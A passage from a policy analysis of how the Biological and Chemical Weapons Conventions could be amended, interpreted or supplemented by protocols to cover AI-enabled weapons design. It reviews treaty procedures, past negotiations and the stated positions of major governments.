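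The annex on verification leaves a little more room for technical changes. Members could plausibly treat a new question to plants that already make declarations, asking whether they run automated or remotely operated processes, as a technical change. Such processes concerned the OPCW's working group on AI. Requiring AI developers to declare their models would be much harder to call technical, because it would extend treaty duties to a new class of companies, many of which have never handled a chemical.

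Sponsors might still try. If a party objects to a proposed change, Article XV allows the Conference to decide, by a two-thirds majority of those voting, both whether to adopt the change and whether it qualifies as administrative or technical. That majority could in theory call a rule on AI "technical" and bind all 193 parties to it 180 days later. The 2021 vote left room for argument about whom it bound, but the text of Article XV is clear that an annex change binds every party. Outvoted governments would therefore have more to complain about. They would say that the majority had evaded the rule that one negative vote defeats an amendment, and they would have a strong case if the change imposed a duty on software companies.

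The BWC has no annexes, so it has no quick procedure either.

| | BWC, Article XI | CWC, main text | CWC, technical changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support needed | Acceptance by 95 of 189 parties | 97 votes in favour, none against | Silence for 90 days after a favourable Council recommendation, or a Conference decision |
| National ratification | By every state that accepts | By every state that voted in favour | None |
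| Binds | States that accept | All 193 parties | All 193 parties |
| Use so far | One proposal, from Iran | Never used to change the treaty | Four new schedule entries in 2019, and a few earlier changes |

### An amendment on AI

The threshold statement needs an amendment more than the other three. The BWC Ad Hoc Group, which negotiated the failed verification protocol, had the same problem with ordinary definitions. Some delegates held that defining the terms of Article I in a protocol would amend the convention outside Article XI. Others replied that inspectors could not work without definitions, and that adopting them for that purpose would not amend the convention. Since delegates could not agree even on whether a protocol could define a biological agent for inspectors, opponents of a numerical limit on AI could easily argue that such a limit belongs in an amendment.

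But a threshold is poorly suited to the amendment procedure because ratification is slow. The CWC opened for signature in January 1993 and had 65 ratifications by December 1996. At that pace, 95 governments would need more than five years to accept a change to the BWC. The best-known recent amendment to a security treaty, the convention on protecting nuclear material, took longer. States adopted it in July 2005, and it took effect in May 2016, after enough of them had ratified it.

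A numerical threshold chosen at the start of an amendment process would probably be out of date by the end. The EU's and California's thresholds for computing power, set only about a year apart, already differ tenfold. General wording stays usable longer, which may be why the BWC's members dropped their list of sciences in 2006. The words that Borkar and colleagues would add to Article I might still make sense in twenty years, but they would not specify which models are too capable.

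Negotiators could put the numerical limit in an annex that the parties can update without ratification, as the CWC's members do with the schedules. That would let them keep the limit current, but states would still have to ratify the amendment that created the annex. Parliaments would also have to accept that officials could later change the limit without them. Governments accepted this for chemicals with hardly any peaceful use, but they would be much more reluctant to accept it for software that their hospitals and companies depend on.

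For the other three statements, an amendment would gain less than it risked. The case is strongest for the assistance statement, because an amendment could close the gap in the BWC's ban on assistance. Extending the ban to cover help to "anyone", as the CWC does, would close the gap for the states that accepted the change. But those states would also be conceding that the article had never covered help to terrorist groups, contrary to the broad reading of the 2006 declaration, and the concession would be most useful to governments that did not accept the amendment. An amendment to Article IV requiring states to regulate AI developers would mainly bind governments that were willing to regulate them anyway.

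Proposing an amendment to confirm that Article I covers AI-designed agents would be worse than doing nothing. A proposal to add words invites the inference that its sponsors did not think the treaty already covered the point, as the tribunal inferred in *Plama v. Bulgaria*. A proposal to reaffirm an existing rule does not. If 60 governments accepted the amendment and the effort then stalled, a state accused of using AI to design a pathogen could argue that those governments had thought the convention needed changing.

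Iran's proposal did not do this kind of damage, because the parties agreed on the ban on use in the same document in which they noted the proposal. That protection depends on consensus, which a sponsor cannot count on. The 2022 review conference, for example, adopted no new statement on use to counter Iran's restated proposal, although the earlier declarations still stood and were clear enough. The parties have not yet adopted such a statement about AI and have only the general phrase about other fields of science. A government that wants to amend either convention to deal with AI should therefore get the coverage statement adopted first.

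## A new protocol

A protocol on AI would leave the text of the BWC or the CWC unchanged and create new duties only for the states that joined it. Each government would have to sign and ratify it separately from the convention, like any other treaty.

Neither convention has an article on protocols, so negotiators could set most of the terms. A protocol would not need acceptance by a majority of the parties, which a BWC amendment requires, and one negative vote would not automatically defeat it, as it would a CWC amendment. Negotiators could choose how many ratifications would bring the protocol into force and let members update its technical parts without ratifying again. They could also include definitions, numerical thresholds, declarations, inspections and an organisation to run them, which a review conference cannot impose by declaration.

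Under the Vienna Convention, a protocol that changes how the parent treaty works among the protocol's members must not take away the other parties' rights. Stricter rules for members' own AI developers would cause no difficulty. A rule against sharing biological design models with non-members would be more doubtful, since Article X of the BWC promises every party the fullest possible exchange for peaceful purposes.

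The BWC's parties spent a decade trying to agree on a protocol that would add inspections, which the 1972 text lacks. Talks on AI would face most of the same problems.

### From a technical study to a mandate

In 1991 governments disagreed about whether anyone could verify a ban on biological weapons. That year's review conference therefore postponed the political question and asked government experts to study the technical one. Diplomats call the group VEREX, short for "verification experts".

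The Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts met four times and finished its *Summary Report* in September 1993. The group had assessed 21 possible measures, from reading scientific journals to stationing inspectors permanently at a plant. The experts agreed by consensus that some would be useful. They also recorded a worry that inspectors might expose companies' secrets or sensitive military information, an objection raised again in 2001.

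The 1991 conference had also decided that the depositaries must call a conference on the experts' report if a majority of the parties asked for one, according to a document of the BWC Special Conference that quotes the decision. The convention then had 134 parties, so 68 requests were enough, and a majority did ask. Governments had adopted this rule by consensus, but calling the conference did not require consensus. Sponsors of a protocol on AI could seek the same arrangement at the 2027 review conference, since it would stop a single government from preventing the next meeting.

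The Special Conference met in September 1994 and created the Ad Hoc Group, open to all parties. The Clinton administration had gone to the conference wanting a binding protocol. The group's mandate, reprinted in Dando and Whitby (2025), was to work out ways to strengthen the convention that could go into a "legally binding instrument". It had to consider measures for all relevant facilities and activities, and the measures had to be reliable, affordable and no more intrusive than necessary. The mandate also covered definitions and objective criteria, including lists of agents and threshold quantities, where particular measures needed them.

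### The chair's text and the American rejection

The Ad Hoc Group began work in 1995, and by the late 1990s delegations had largely agreed on several articles of a draft protocol. In *Article IX*, Kenyon, Pearson and Sims saw a clear political will to finish before the 2001 review conference. Their paper dealt with the article that would have set up an organisation to run the protocol, something the BWC had never had.

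Many passages were still in square brackets, however, and on 30 March 2001 the chair, Ambassador Tibor Tóth of Hungary, put forward his own complete compromise, the 210-page "composite text". Governments would have had to declare certain laboratories and production plants, the new organisation's staff would have visited some of them, and members could have asked for an investigation if they suspected a breach. According to Rissanen's *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining*, nobody knew beforehand how delegations would receive the text, but the session that discussed it in April and May ended with applause.

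The next session opened on 23 July. Pearson, Dando and Sims report in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol* that speakers for more than 50 of the roughly 55 states taking part supported using Tóth's text as the basis for a decision before the review conference. On 25 July, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States could not support the text.

The *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), published by USINFO, the US government's information service, gives the main US reasons for rejecting the protocol. Mahley said it would "not improve our ability to verify compliance" and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. According to the Arms Control Association, he also thought the text would do little as a deterrent. The United States could not accept it "even with changes" and did not want the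 negotiations to continue on the same approach.

The objection about verification had some merit. A government that wanted a secret programme would not have declared it, and a visit to a vaccine plant could not show what another laboratory was doing. But supporters did not need to believe the protocol would catch every violator. James Leonard, a former American ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, told a congressional hearing two weeks before the rejection that the text was clearly imperfect but that completing it would still improve American security (USINFO, 2001).

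The United States ended the negotiations, but they might have failed anyway. Other governments were still holding out for their own demands, and some analysts think this would have led to deadlock. More than 50 states had accepted the text as a basis for decisions, though this did not mean they accepted every clause.

At his press conference, Mahley pointed out that all 143 parties had to obey the BWC's prohibitions with or without a protocol, according to another USINFO report (2001). A protocol adds duties, so its failure gives a court very little evidence of what the parent treaty already means. A failed AI protocol would therefore do less legal damage than a failed amendment, as long as its sponsors had not described it as the way to bring AI under the convention.

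### The mandate that nobody ended

The Ad Hoc Group never met again, but it still formally exists. The American proposal to end its mandate broke up the 2001 review conference, and the parties left the mandate in place when they met again in November 2002.

Governments have since been careful to preserve the Ad Hoc Group's 1994 mandate. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) notes that the decision that set up the present Working Group does not "supersede, supplant or change" that mandate. In principle the parties could reconvene the Ad Hoc Group and ask it to finish its work.

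They could probably bring AI into that work, because the mandate covers relevant "activities" as well as facilities, and a delegation could argue that training a model to design viruses is such an activity. Sponsors would not have to negotiate a new mandate, but the parties would still need broad agreement to fund and reconvene the group. A government opposed to a binding protocol would have no reason to agree, and the old mandate does not oblige it to attend.

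### The Working Group of 2022–2026

The 2022 review conference set up the Working Group on the strengthening of the convention and gave it seven topics, including scientific developments, national implementation, and compliance and verification. The group reports to the review conference of 2027. Leonardo Bencini, who presided in 2022, has said the conference's main achievement was breaking a 21-year deadlock by putting verification back on the agenda.

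The group decides by consensus. It failed to reach agreement in December 2024 and again in December 2025, when it moved some of the days planned for its August session to a new session the following February. CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions. A week before the August session, the two governments agreed to cooperate more closely on the BWC. The United States was also an obstacle in August. It was the only country to oppose a compromise on how to choose scientific experts, and it objected to letting donors outside the membership pay into a fund for cooperation.

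The chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, tracks progress by colour. Delegates mark text green once they have accepted it in a formal meeting and yellow if they have accepted it only informally. The August session began badly because several delegations refused to accept formally some paragraphs they had already accepted informally. Meyer adjourned early on the first day and told delegates to go home and consider whether they wanted to be serious.

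By the end of the week, 93.5 per cent of the text was green or yellow, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The figure is a weaker sign of agreement than it seems, because even the green paragraphs are provisional. If governments do not accept the whole report, none of them has to stand by the parts it accepted. Some of the hardest questions are also unsettled, including whether the new bodies must decide by consensus and what to say about trade sanctions and refused exports.

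The draft contains little about AI, but two of the planned bodies would matter for an AI protocol. One is a mechanism for reviewing science. In August, delegates agreed that its Review Group would report every year and that the parties could create temporary groups on particular subjects. A temporary group on AI could work on how to measure the help a model gives to someone making a weapon, the problem that makes a threshold so hard to write.

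The other is an open-ended working group on compliance and verification, which the 2027 conference would establish. CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026) describes a clear consensus on creating the group but several disputes about what it should do. The chair's text referred to "possible legally-binding measures", the wording used in 2022. Some delegations reply that no verification system works unless it is binding. Others accept that the core of the system must be binding but would add voluntary measures.

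The dispute over scope matters more for AI. In February 2026 the United States proposed that the new group concentrate on Articles I and II, which ban the weapons and require states to destroy them or convert them to peaceful use. Many delegations wanted a wider scope, some because they hope to include Article X's promises on cooperation and others because the convention contains further prohibitions. The American proposal would exclude Article III, on assistance, and Article IV, on national measures, from verification. The assistance and prevention statements rest on those two articles, so the group could discuss a state laboratory that uses AI to design a pathogen, but not a government that lets its companies sell the same tool to anyone. In August delegates settled almost all of the list of subjects by borrowing language from Article I.

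The group's tenth and last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged delegates to agree on the report that week and warned that AI and other advances were making biology's destructive power more accessible, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. The annual Meeting of States Parties is scheduled for 14 to 16 December. Bencini had warned in August that the process might collapse without an agreement, and that the parties would then be back where they were in 2021, because nobody would repeat the exercise.

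Even a successful report would be only an early step towards a protocol. The open-ended group would discuss verification, and the parties would then have to agree to negotiate. The earlier effort took ten years from the 1991 decision to the American rejection. At the same pace, a process starting in 2027 would produce a draft in about 2037.

### Autonomous weapons and the word "negotiate"

States have recently tried to start negotiations on a protocol about another use of AI, lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers through five protocols, and its 128 parties decide by consensus. In 2013 they agreed to discuss autonomous weapons. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* describes three informal meetings of experts between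 2014 and 2016, before a formal group took over.

Under a mandate agreed in 2023, the formal group was to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". It had to do so without prejudging the kind of instrument (CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties, 2025). Delegates could therefore discuss what a treaty might contain without having agreed to write one.

The CCW's review conference of November 2026 had to decide whether to go further. Seven states, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, wanted a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, proposed 2028, with fifteen days of negotiations in both 2027 and 2028. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on the subject in late October.

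Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened over the last two days. His organisation, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, but the order of events is clear enough. By Thursday evening, delegates had put the operative words in square brackets. On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared on the screen, and few people seemed to know what that was. It became a protocol again, then an instrument with "the presumption of a protocol", and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text still contained the verb "negotiate". Russia reportedly objected, and by half past three the verb had been changed to "elaborate".

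The parties thus agreed to spend two more years developing an instrument whose legal status remains open. *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) likewise blames Russia for the failure to start formal negotiations, while activists quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also blamed the United States. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement but acknowledged that the glass might be half empty.

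The CCW case is an imperfect guide to the BWC, because major powers want autonomous weapons and expect to use them, whereas no government defends a right to biological weapons. But opponents of a CCW protocol did not have to defend autonomous weapons. They only had to reject a verb in the proposed mandate. Sponsors of an AI protocol under the BWC would face the same tactic when they asked for a mandate, and it has already appeared in the Working Group's dispute over the term "legally-binding".

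### A protocol that states join one by one

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries use nuclear material peacefully, found a way to expand inspections without needing consensus among all treaty members. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme while the agency checked only the material Iraq had declared. In 1997 the agency's Board of Governors approved a model text, the Additional Protocol, to give inspectors more information and wider access.

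Each state concludes its own additional protocol with the International Atomic Energy Agency, based on the agency's model. The members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty never had to adopt the model at a conference, so no state could prevent another from accepting it.

Two features of the IAEA's Additional Protocol would suit AI. First, governments must report research on the nuclear fuel cycle even when it involves no nuclear material, as well as factories that make items such as centrifuge parts. This is relevant to biological design models, because the work that deserves attention happens before anyone handles a pathogen. Second, the IAEA's Board of Governors can update the protocol's lists of activities and equipment on expert advice, and the changes take effect four months later. An AI threshold would need a similar clause.

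More than 140 states have brought an additional protocol with the IAEA into force, but the process has been slow. The United States signed in 1998 and brought its protocol into force in 2009. Because joining is voluntary, the system is weakest in the countries that worry others most. Iran signed in 2003 and applied the protocol without ratifying it, stopped in 2006, resumed in 2016 and stopped again in 2021.

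Countries that stay out of a protocol can lose benefits, though. The IAEA can conclude that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use only if the country has an additional protocol as well as the ordinary safeguards agreement. The main group of nuclear suppliers also requires a protocol, or an equivalent regional arrangement, before selling enrichment technology. An AI protocol would need similar incentives, such as easier access to members' most capable models for vaccine research. Non-members would call that discrimination under Article X, as they have done with export controls for more than thirty years.

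The nuclear protocol built on an agency that already had inspectors and safeguards agreements. The BWC has no comparable agency, only four administrative staff. The CWC is much better suited to this approach because the OPCW has inspectors, and Article VIII allows its Executive Council to conclude agreements with states if the Conference of the States Parties approves. Two-thirds of the members voting could approve a model agreement under which a willing government would report on AI tools for chemistry and let the Secretariat examine how developers control them. Opponents could vote against the model, but if it passed, they could not stop a government from signing it.

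| | BWC verification protocol | CCW talks on autonomous weapons | IAEA Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to agree on the text | All negotiating states | All parties present | The Board of Governors, then each state for itself |
| Whom it would bind or binds | States that ratified | States that accepted | States that conclude one |
| Result | Abandoned in 2001 | Two more years of talks | In force for more than 140 states |

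### What an AI protocol could contain

Negotiators could use the protocol's preamble to reaffirm that, for all parties to the convention, Article I already covers AI-designed pathogens. This statement does not belong among the protocol's obligations, because a state that had not joined the protocol might then argue that it had never promised to treat such pathogens as biological weapons.

A protocol would improve on the assistance statement where the existing articles are vague or silent. Its members could close the gap in Article III by banning knowing help to any person or group seeking biological weapons. They would need to state that this ban does not imply Article III never covered terrorists, a concession that an amendment might make. They could also write a rule for open-weight models, such as requiring tests for dangerous biological abilities before release.

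The prevention statement would benefit even more from a protocol. The protocol could specify licences, tests, incident reports and minimum penalties, and members would be obliged to each other to adopt these measures, instead of each government deciding what regulation means.

The threshold statement needs either an amendment or a protocol, and a protocol is more practical because its members could keep the threshold up to date. But they would have little reason to keep the statement's presumption of guilt, which its sponsors needed to connect a capability score to the words "no justification" in Article I. In a separate treaty, a high score could trigger duties, such as declaring the model, testing it and protecting it from theft. A vaccine institute that met these duties could keep its best design tool.

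Inspection would be the hardest part. The American objections of 2001 apply to AI with greater force, because an inspector who copied a company's model would have taken the product itself, whereas a visitor to a fermentation plant leaves the plant behind. A government could also train a model in a declared computing centre and run it somewhere else. Large training runs are fairly easy to notice, but specialised biological models need far less computing power than general-purpose chatbots, so a threshold based on computing power could miss the models most useful for designing a virus. (The United States, which rejected inspections in 2001, proposed in 2025 to use AI itself for verifying the BWC.)

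A first protocol would therefore do better to rely on things that outsiders can check. Without needing the model's weights, inspectors could check whether a developer had tested its model, kept records of who used it, and reported incidents.

### Whether a protocol among willing states is worth having

If consensus fails, the governments that want a protocol could negotiate one on their own, as happened with anti-personnel mines. In the mid-1990s the CCW's members agreed on only modest limits, so a group of states led by Canada wrote a complete ban outside the CCW and opened it for signature in 1997. Most states have joined, but the United States, Russia and China have not. In 2025 five European members, including Poland and Finland, gave notice of withdrawal because they feared an attack by Russia, which was free to keep its mines.

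In August a few BWC delegates suggested privately that another forum might be better for controlling biological weapons, and Guthrie named the Geneva Protocol of 1925 as an obvious choice. It has no counterpart to the BWC's Article X, so its members could discuss scientific advice or investigations of alleged attacks without bargaining over technology transfers. But the Geneva Protocol bans only the use of weapons, and most concerns about AI arise long before anyone uses one.

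Membership would matter more for AI than for mines. A country can get rid of its own mines even if others keep theirs, but forbidding its companies to publish dangerous models doesn't stop people there from downloading models published in countries that allow it. A protocol that included neither the United States nor China would leave out the home countries of most leading AI developers and could do little about open release.

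Suppose that Britain, Canada, France, Japan and the Netherlands, which signed both the Seoul ministerial statement of 2024 and the Paris Call of November 2026, concluded a protocol alone. They could require foreign developers to pass a common biological safety test before selling in any of the five countries. A large company would probably run the test once and sell the tested version everywhere, so the rule would have effects outside the five countries. The five could do much of this through national law, but a protocol would add a shared test, mutual checks and a promise that would be harder for a new government to drop.

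A protocol among a smaller group of states is worth having if its duties are modest and other states can join later, because they would then be joining a working system instead of a draft. The wider talks should still continue, since the protocol's inspectors could not reach a weapons programme in a non-member state. Members would also have to avoid describing their rules as the meaning of the BWC, because states that reject the protocol might then reject that interpretation too.

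The clause on when the protocol takes effect would need particular care. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty requires ratification by 44 named states and has still not taken effect because some of them have not ratified it. The mine ban treaty needed only 40 ratifications, from any states, and took effect in 1999 without the largest military powers. An AI protocol could combine the two methods. Reporting and testing duties could start after a small number of ratifications, while inspections and limits on open release could wait until the states with the leading developers had joined.

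## What the main governments have said about AI in these treaties

A single government can block a BWC declaration, a CWC amendment or a mandate to negotiate a BWC protocol, so the views of a few governments matter as much as the law. Governments have discussed AI as a risk that the bans must cover, as a tool for checking compliance, and as a technology that advanced countries should share. Most of their recorded statements concern checking compliance and sharing technology. They usually mention risk as a reason for vigilance and rarely connect it to a particular article.

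### The United States

President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This surprised diplomats, because the United States had ended the protocol talks in 2001 and had avoided the subject since. According to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, the passage took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech, and neither the White House nor the State Department published a plan explaining it.

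In October the United States (2025) asked the Assembly's disarmament committee to join it in developing "trustworthy 21st century tools" for enforcing, verifying and implementing the BWC. Five days later it told the same committee that efforts to control AI through the UN or other global bodies were "counterproductive". The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) also predicted that AI would increase confidence in arms control agreements. These positions are compatible because Washington wants AI to help monitor biological weapons programmes but doesn't want an international body to monitor AI developers.

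Details were expected at the BWC meetings that December. The United States submitted no working paper but held a lunchtime event. *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), the US advertisement for the event, gave "What exactly is AI?" as the first question on the programme. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, said AI could help governments fill in their confidence-building returns, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, detect an attack early and trace its source. He mentioned verification in the last paragraph of his remarks but did not link it to AI.

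DiNanno also suggested better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which he connected to Articles IV and X. This is the closest an American official has come to linking AI with the duty to prevent violations at home. But he described AI as a way for governments to carry out Article IV, whereas the prevention statement would use Article IV to regulate the companies that make AI.

The initiative had little to build on by then. In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) had urged BWC members to treat the speech as a political opening rather than get stuck on its technical flaws, and was already warning that Washington might drop the commitment. CBW Events reported that in August 2026 the American delegation raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in the draft text on verification.

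The American position at the OPCW is similar. In *Emerging Technology*, Ambassador Nicole Shampaine told the Executive Council that she hoped AI could remain "an apolitical, technical topic" there, and cautioned against using technical forums to advance "political messages or initiatives". She would probably regard a decision on what the CWC requires of AI developers as a political initiative.

By November 2026 Trump sounded less dismissive of AI's dangers. Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026) quoted him as not minding "guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). The prevention statement would meet American opposition as drafted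 because it contains the word "regulation". The coverage statement is much easier for the United States to accept because it restricts weapons and places no requirements on AI companies.

### Russia

Two days after Trump's speech, the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called the American initiative "brilliant" but said it must be documented, TASS reported. According to the online magazine Responsible Statecraft, he suggested negotiating the proposal and writing it into international agreements. Russia had wanted a binding instrument long before this initiative. In an April 2024 text on the Russian website Embassy Life, it called for a legally binding protocol "relating to all Articles of the Convention" and blamed the United States for blocking one since 2001.

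The two governments agree that AI might help with verification but disagree about whether a treaty should follow. They also differ on scope, which matters for AI companies because a protocol on all the articles would include Article III on assistance and Article IV on national measures, which the United States has tried to keep out of the planned verification talks.

Russia has said much less about AI as a risk under the BWC. It accepted the 2016 declaration, which applies Article I to all relevant fields of science, so it has no obvious reason to reject the coverage statement. But it voted against the General Assembly's 2024 resolution affirming that international law applies to military AI. It also insists on consensus, even for scientific advice. According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, its delegate asked on 21 August 2026 to keep a paragraph on the planned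 science mechanism in brackets because it was linked to the consensus principle. If the mechanism works by consensus, Russia could hold up any finding about AI that it disliked.

Russia argued in 2021 that OPCW members could not add obligations by majority decision. It would presumably make the same argument against a prevention or threshold statement adopted by vote. It could accept either one in a negotiated protocol without contradicting itself, though there is no sign that it wants to.

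### China

China's main contribution to the BWC's work on new science is the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a voluntary code for scientists. Researchers from Tianjin University, Johns Hopkins University in the United States and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, completed the guidelines in 2021. They set out ten principles that institutions can use to write their own codes of conduct, on matters such as research oversight and training. They apply to scientists in general and do not deal specifically with AI.

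Even so, delegates have disagreed over how warmly to mention the guidelines. According to China, an early text of the Working Group's report said that states would "endorse" them. In the October 2025 draft by the chair of the BWC Working Group, states would "welcome" them as "one of the useful models for voluntary use". By August 2026 the verb was "acknowledge". The United States then proposed deleting the sentence, Iran preferred to "take note", and China replied that "acknowledge" was as far as it could go. Since even a voluntary code has been this contentious, sponsors of a sentence on AI can expect a long argument over its verb.

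China talks about AI at the OPCW mostly as something for countries to develop together. It hosted a workshop in Shanghai on AI and chemical security, and in 2025 an expert from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, briefed the OPCW's working group on AI. According to the OPCW's meeting summary (2025), he described the institute's support for partners, including the BRICS group of emerging economies, and said that those countries saw a need to cooperate on AI for the benefit of society. His remarks as an expert do not commit the Chinese government, but they fit the 2024 UN resolution China led on building AI capacity in developing countries.

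China's clearest text on the risk is still its non-binding 2024 AI safety framework, which does not show that China accepts a treaty duty.

China may care as much about how a text is adopted as about its content. At the OPCW's conference in November 2025, it circulated a position paper with four initiatives, including one on safeguarding developing countries' rights and interests. CGTN's *China calls for multilateralism in prohibition of chemical weapons* (2025) lists Brazil, Qatar, Mongolia, Russia, Uganda and Venezuela among the supporters. Uganda's ambassador agreed that the OPCW should decide by consensus but said that consensus "has not been easy". China would probably accept the coverage statement if members adopted it by consensus, but might well oppose it if its sponsors forced a vote.

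### Iran and the non-aligned states

The oldest obstacle to new BWC rules is the fear that exporters will use them as another reason to refuse technology. Iran, Cuba and other members of the Non-Aligned Movement argue that Western export controls and sanctions break the promise of peaceful exchange in Article X. Exporting countries reply that each government must be free to refuse a sale that might help a weapons programme.

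Delegates argued over individual words in this dispute on 20 August 2026, according to the transcript by the United Nations (2026). India and Norway had proposed a compromise on what a new advisory group for cooperation should do. Australia wanted the group to discuss "challenges" to cooperation, while Cuba, Belarus and Iran wanted to keep the word "obstacles", which suggests that someone created them. Another clause would have called on governments to keep their transfer rules consistent with the convention. China wanted the clause to refer to Article X, and Iran wanted it to mention export control regimes. The French delegate did not see how anyone could comply with the whole convention without complying with Article X. The United States proposed adding that national controls on transfers were important for preventing proliferation, and Belarus asked who would decide that.

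Delegates did agree on one change. The draft referred to cooperation for "purposes not prohibited" by the convention, and Cuba asked for "peaceful purposes", the wording of Article X. The chair, Ambassador Meyer, hesitated, saying "Maybe what's peaceful for me is not peaceful for you", but accepted Cuba's wording when nobody insisted on the alternative. His concern applies more strongly to the presumption in the threshold statement.

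The non-aligned states' concern about AI can be inferred from this. If a hospital laboratory in Tehran asked a foreign company for access to a model that designs proteins, the company's government could already block the request under its own law. If a review conference declared that supplying an AI system can be prohibited assistance, the government could also say that the BWC required the refusal. Iran would want protection against that, as would many countries with better relations with the West.

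At the August session, delegates accepted a paragraph on restrictions on transfers after its drafters reworded it to recall what earlier review conferences had agreed. Sponsors of an assistance statement could take the same approach by recalling the old sentence on peaceful transfers.

AI does not seem to be a priority for Iran in these talks. When the August session opened, Iran had submitted the only working paper from any government, and it was about prohibiting attacks on peaceful medical and biological facilities.

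### The European Union and Britain

The clearest European statements about AI as a risk are outside the two treaties, in the EU's AI Act and the 2024 Seoul ministerial statement, which Britain and the EU both signed. Neither text presents AI rules as a treaty obligation.

In the BWC, European governments have focused more on verification in general than on using AI for it. The Netherlands, for example, led the August consultations on verification.

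The Europeans offer money for cooperation but defend controls on transfers. Britain, France and the EU helped pay for 33 experts from developing countries to attend the August session. The Dutch delegate warned that if the EU could not contribute to the planned cooperation fund, the Netherlands was unlikely to contribute alone. One of the fund's aims is to help members take "full benefit" of relevant advances in science, so it could presumably pay for AI tools. In the talks on transfer controls, India grouped France, Germany and Italy with the United States and Australia, on the opposite side from Cuba, Iran, Belarus and China.

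The EU already regulates the developers of the most capable models, so it would give up nothing by supporting the prevention statement. Britain has no comparable law and might prefer a weaker verb. Neither would have a reason to support the threshold statement, which is much stricter than the EU's own law.

### Smaller states at the OPCW

In a short speech in November 2025, Senegal's ambassador named automated synthesis, autonomous laboratories and models that design new molecules as reasons for vigilance (Ba Faye 2025, *Emerging Technologies*). She also saw great opportunities for AI in verification and early detection, and asked for more AI training and infrastructure in Africa so that the digital divide would not become "a security divide".

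Ba Faye went further than the larger powers on one point by supporting international standards for governing AI based on transparency, accountability and "equitable access". These standards would have a similar aim to the prevention statement, but she did not say that Article VII or any other part of the CWC requires them. Her call for "equitable access" also shows what Senegal would want in return.

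South Korea was more cautious at the same conference. In *Emerging technologies* it noted "the dual nature of AI", as both a tool for peaceful chemistry and verification and a possible source of new risks to the ban. It welcomed the OPCW working group's study and looked forward to the results, but did not ask for a decision.

### Has anyone proposed an interpretation?

No government appears to have proposed wording on how either convention applies to AI. The closest text is in the chair's October 2025 draft for the BWC, which refers to "emerging and converging technologies" but does not name AI. Under one paragraph, states should develop "necessary measures" to "prohibit and prevent the possible intentional misuse of biology" arising from those technologies, taking account of national circumstances and international instruments.

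The drafters borrowed "necessary measures" and "prohibit and prevent" from Article IV, so a government could cite the paragraph as a sign that the duty in Article IV extends to misuse made possible by AI. But the word "should" applies to taking account of national circumstances, and the wording presupposes that governments are already developing the measures. An opponent could therefore read the paragraph as a reminder that each state is free to choose. Delegates have revised the draft repeatedly since then.

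Independent experts have gone further than governments. In UNIDIR's *Panelists’ Recommendations* (2026), Cassidy Nelson proposed that AI and the life sciences should be the first subject for the BWC's planned science mechanism, and that codes of conduct should cover "professionals in artificial intelligence and computational biology". Her only proposal that interprets the treaty's words would count cloud computing as assistance under Article X, to share AI more widely. Another panellist, Geoffrey Otim, recommended a common safety framework for AI design tools, with graded access and agreed danger zones. This resembles a capability threshold, but he presented it as a new framework and did not derive it from Article I.

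The lack of government proposals has a fairly innocent explanation. No government has argued that a pathogen falls outside the BWC because an AI system designed it, and few diplomats spend time on a sentence that nobody disputes. The parties have also had no review conference since 2022 at which to adopt a sentence confirming that the convention covers such pathogens. A government that privately accepts the point might still hesitate to endorse it in a text that also addresses export controls.

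### What each government might accept

No government has commented on the four statements, so every entry in this table is an inference from its positions on related questions.

| | Coverage | Assistance | Prevention | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, if it concerns only weapons | Knowing help only | No, unless voluntary | No |
| Russia | Probably, by consensus | Perhaps | Only in a protocol | Only in a protocol, if at all |
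| China | Yes, by consensus | With a reminder about Article X | As voluntary guidance | No |
| Iran and its allies | Probably | Only with strong protection for transfers | As voluntary guidance, with technical help | No |
| EU and Britain | Yes | Yes, for knowing help | EU yes, Britain perhaps | No |
| Senegal | Yes | Probably, with fair access | Yes, with fair access | Unclear |
| South Korea | Yes | Probably | Unclear | Unclear |

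The entries on assistance leave the most room for a bargain. Fluegel suggests that the United States could supply American AI tools to poorer countries for medical research and for preparing their BWC returns. Washington could present this as an export success and cooperation under Article X. Senegal might then have good reason to accept a sentence on prohibited assistance, because it would be receiving the technology it feared losing.

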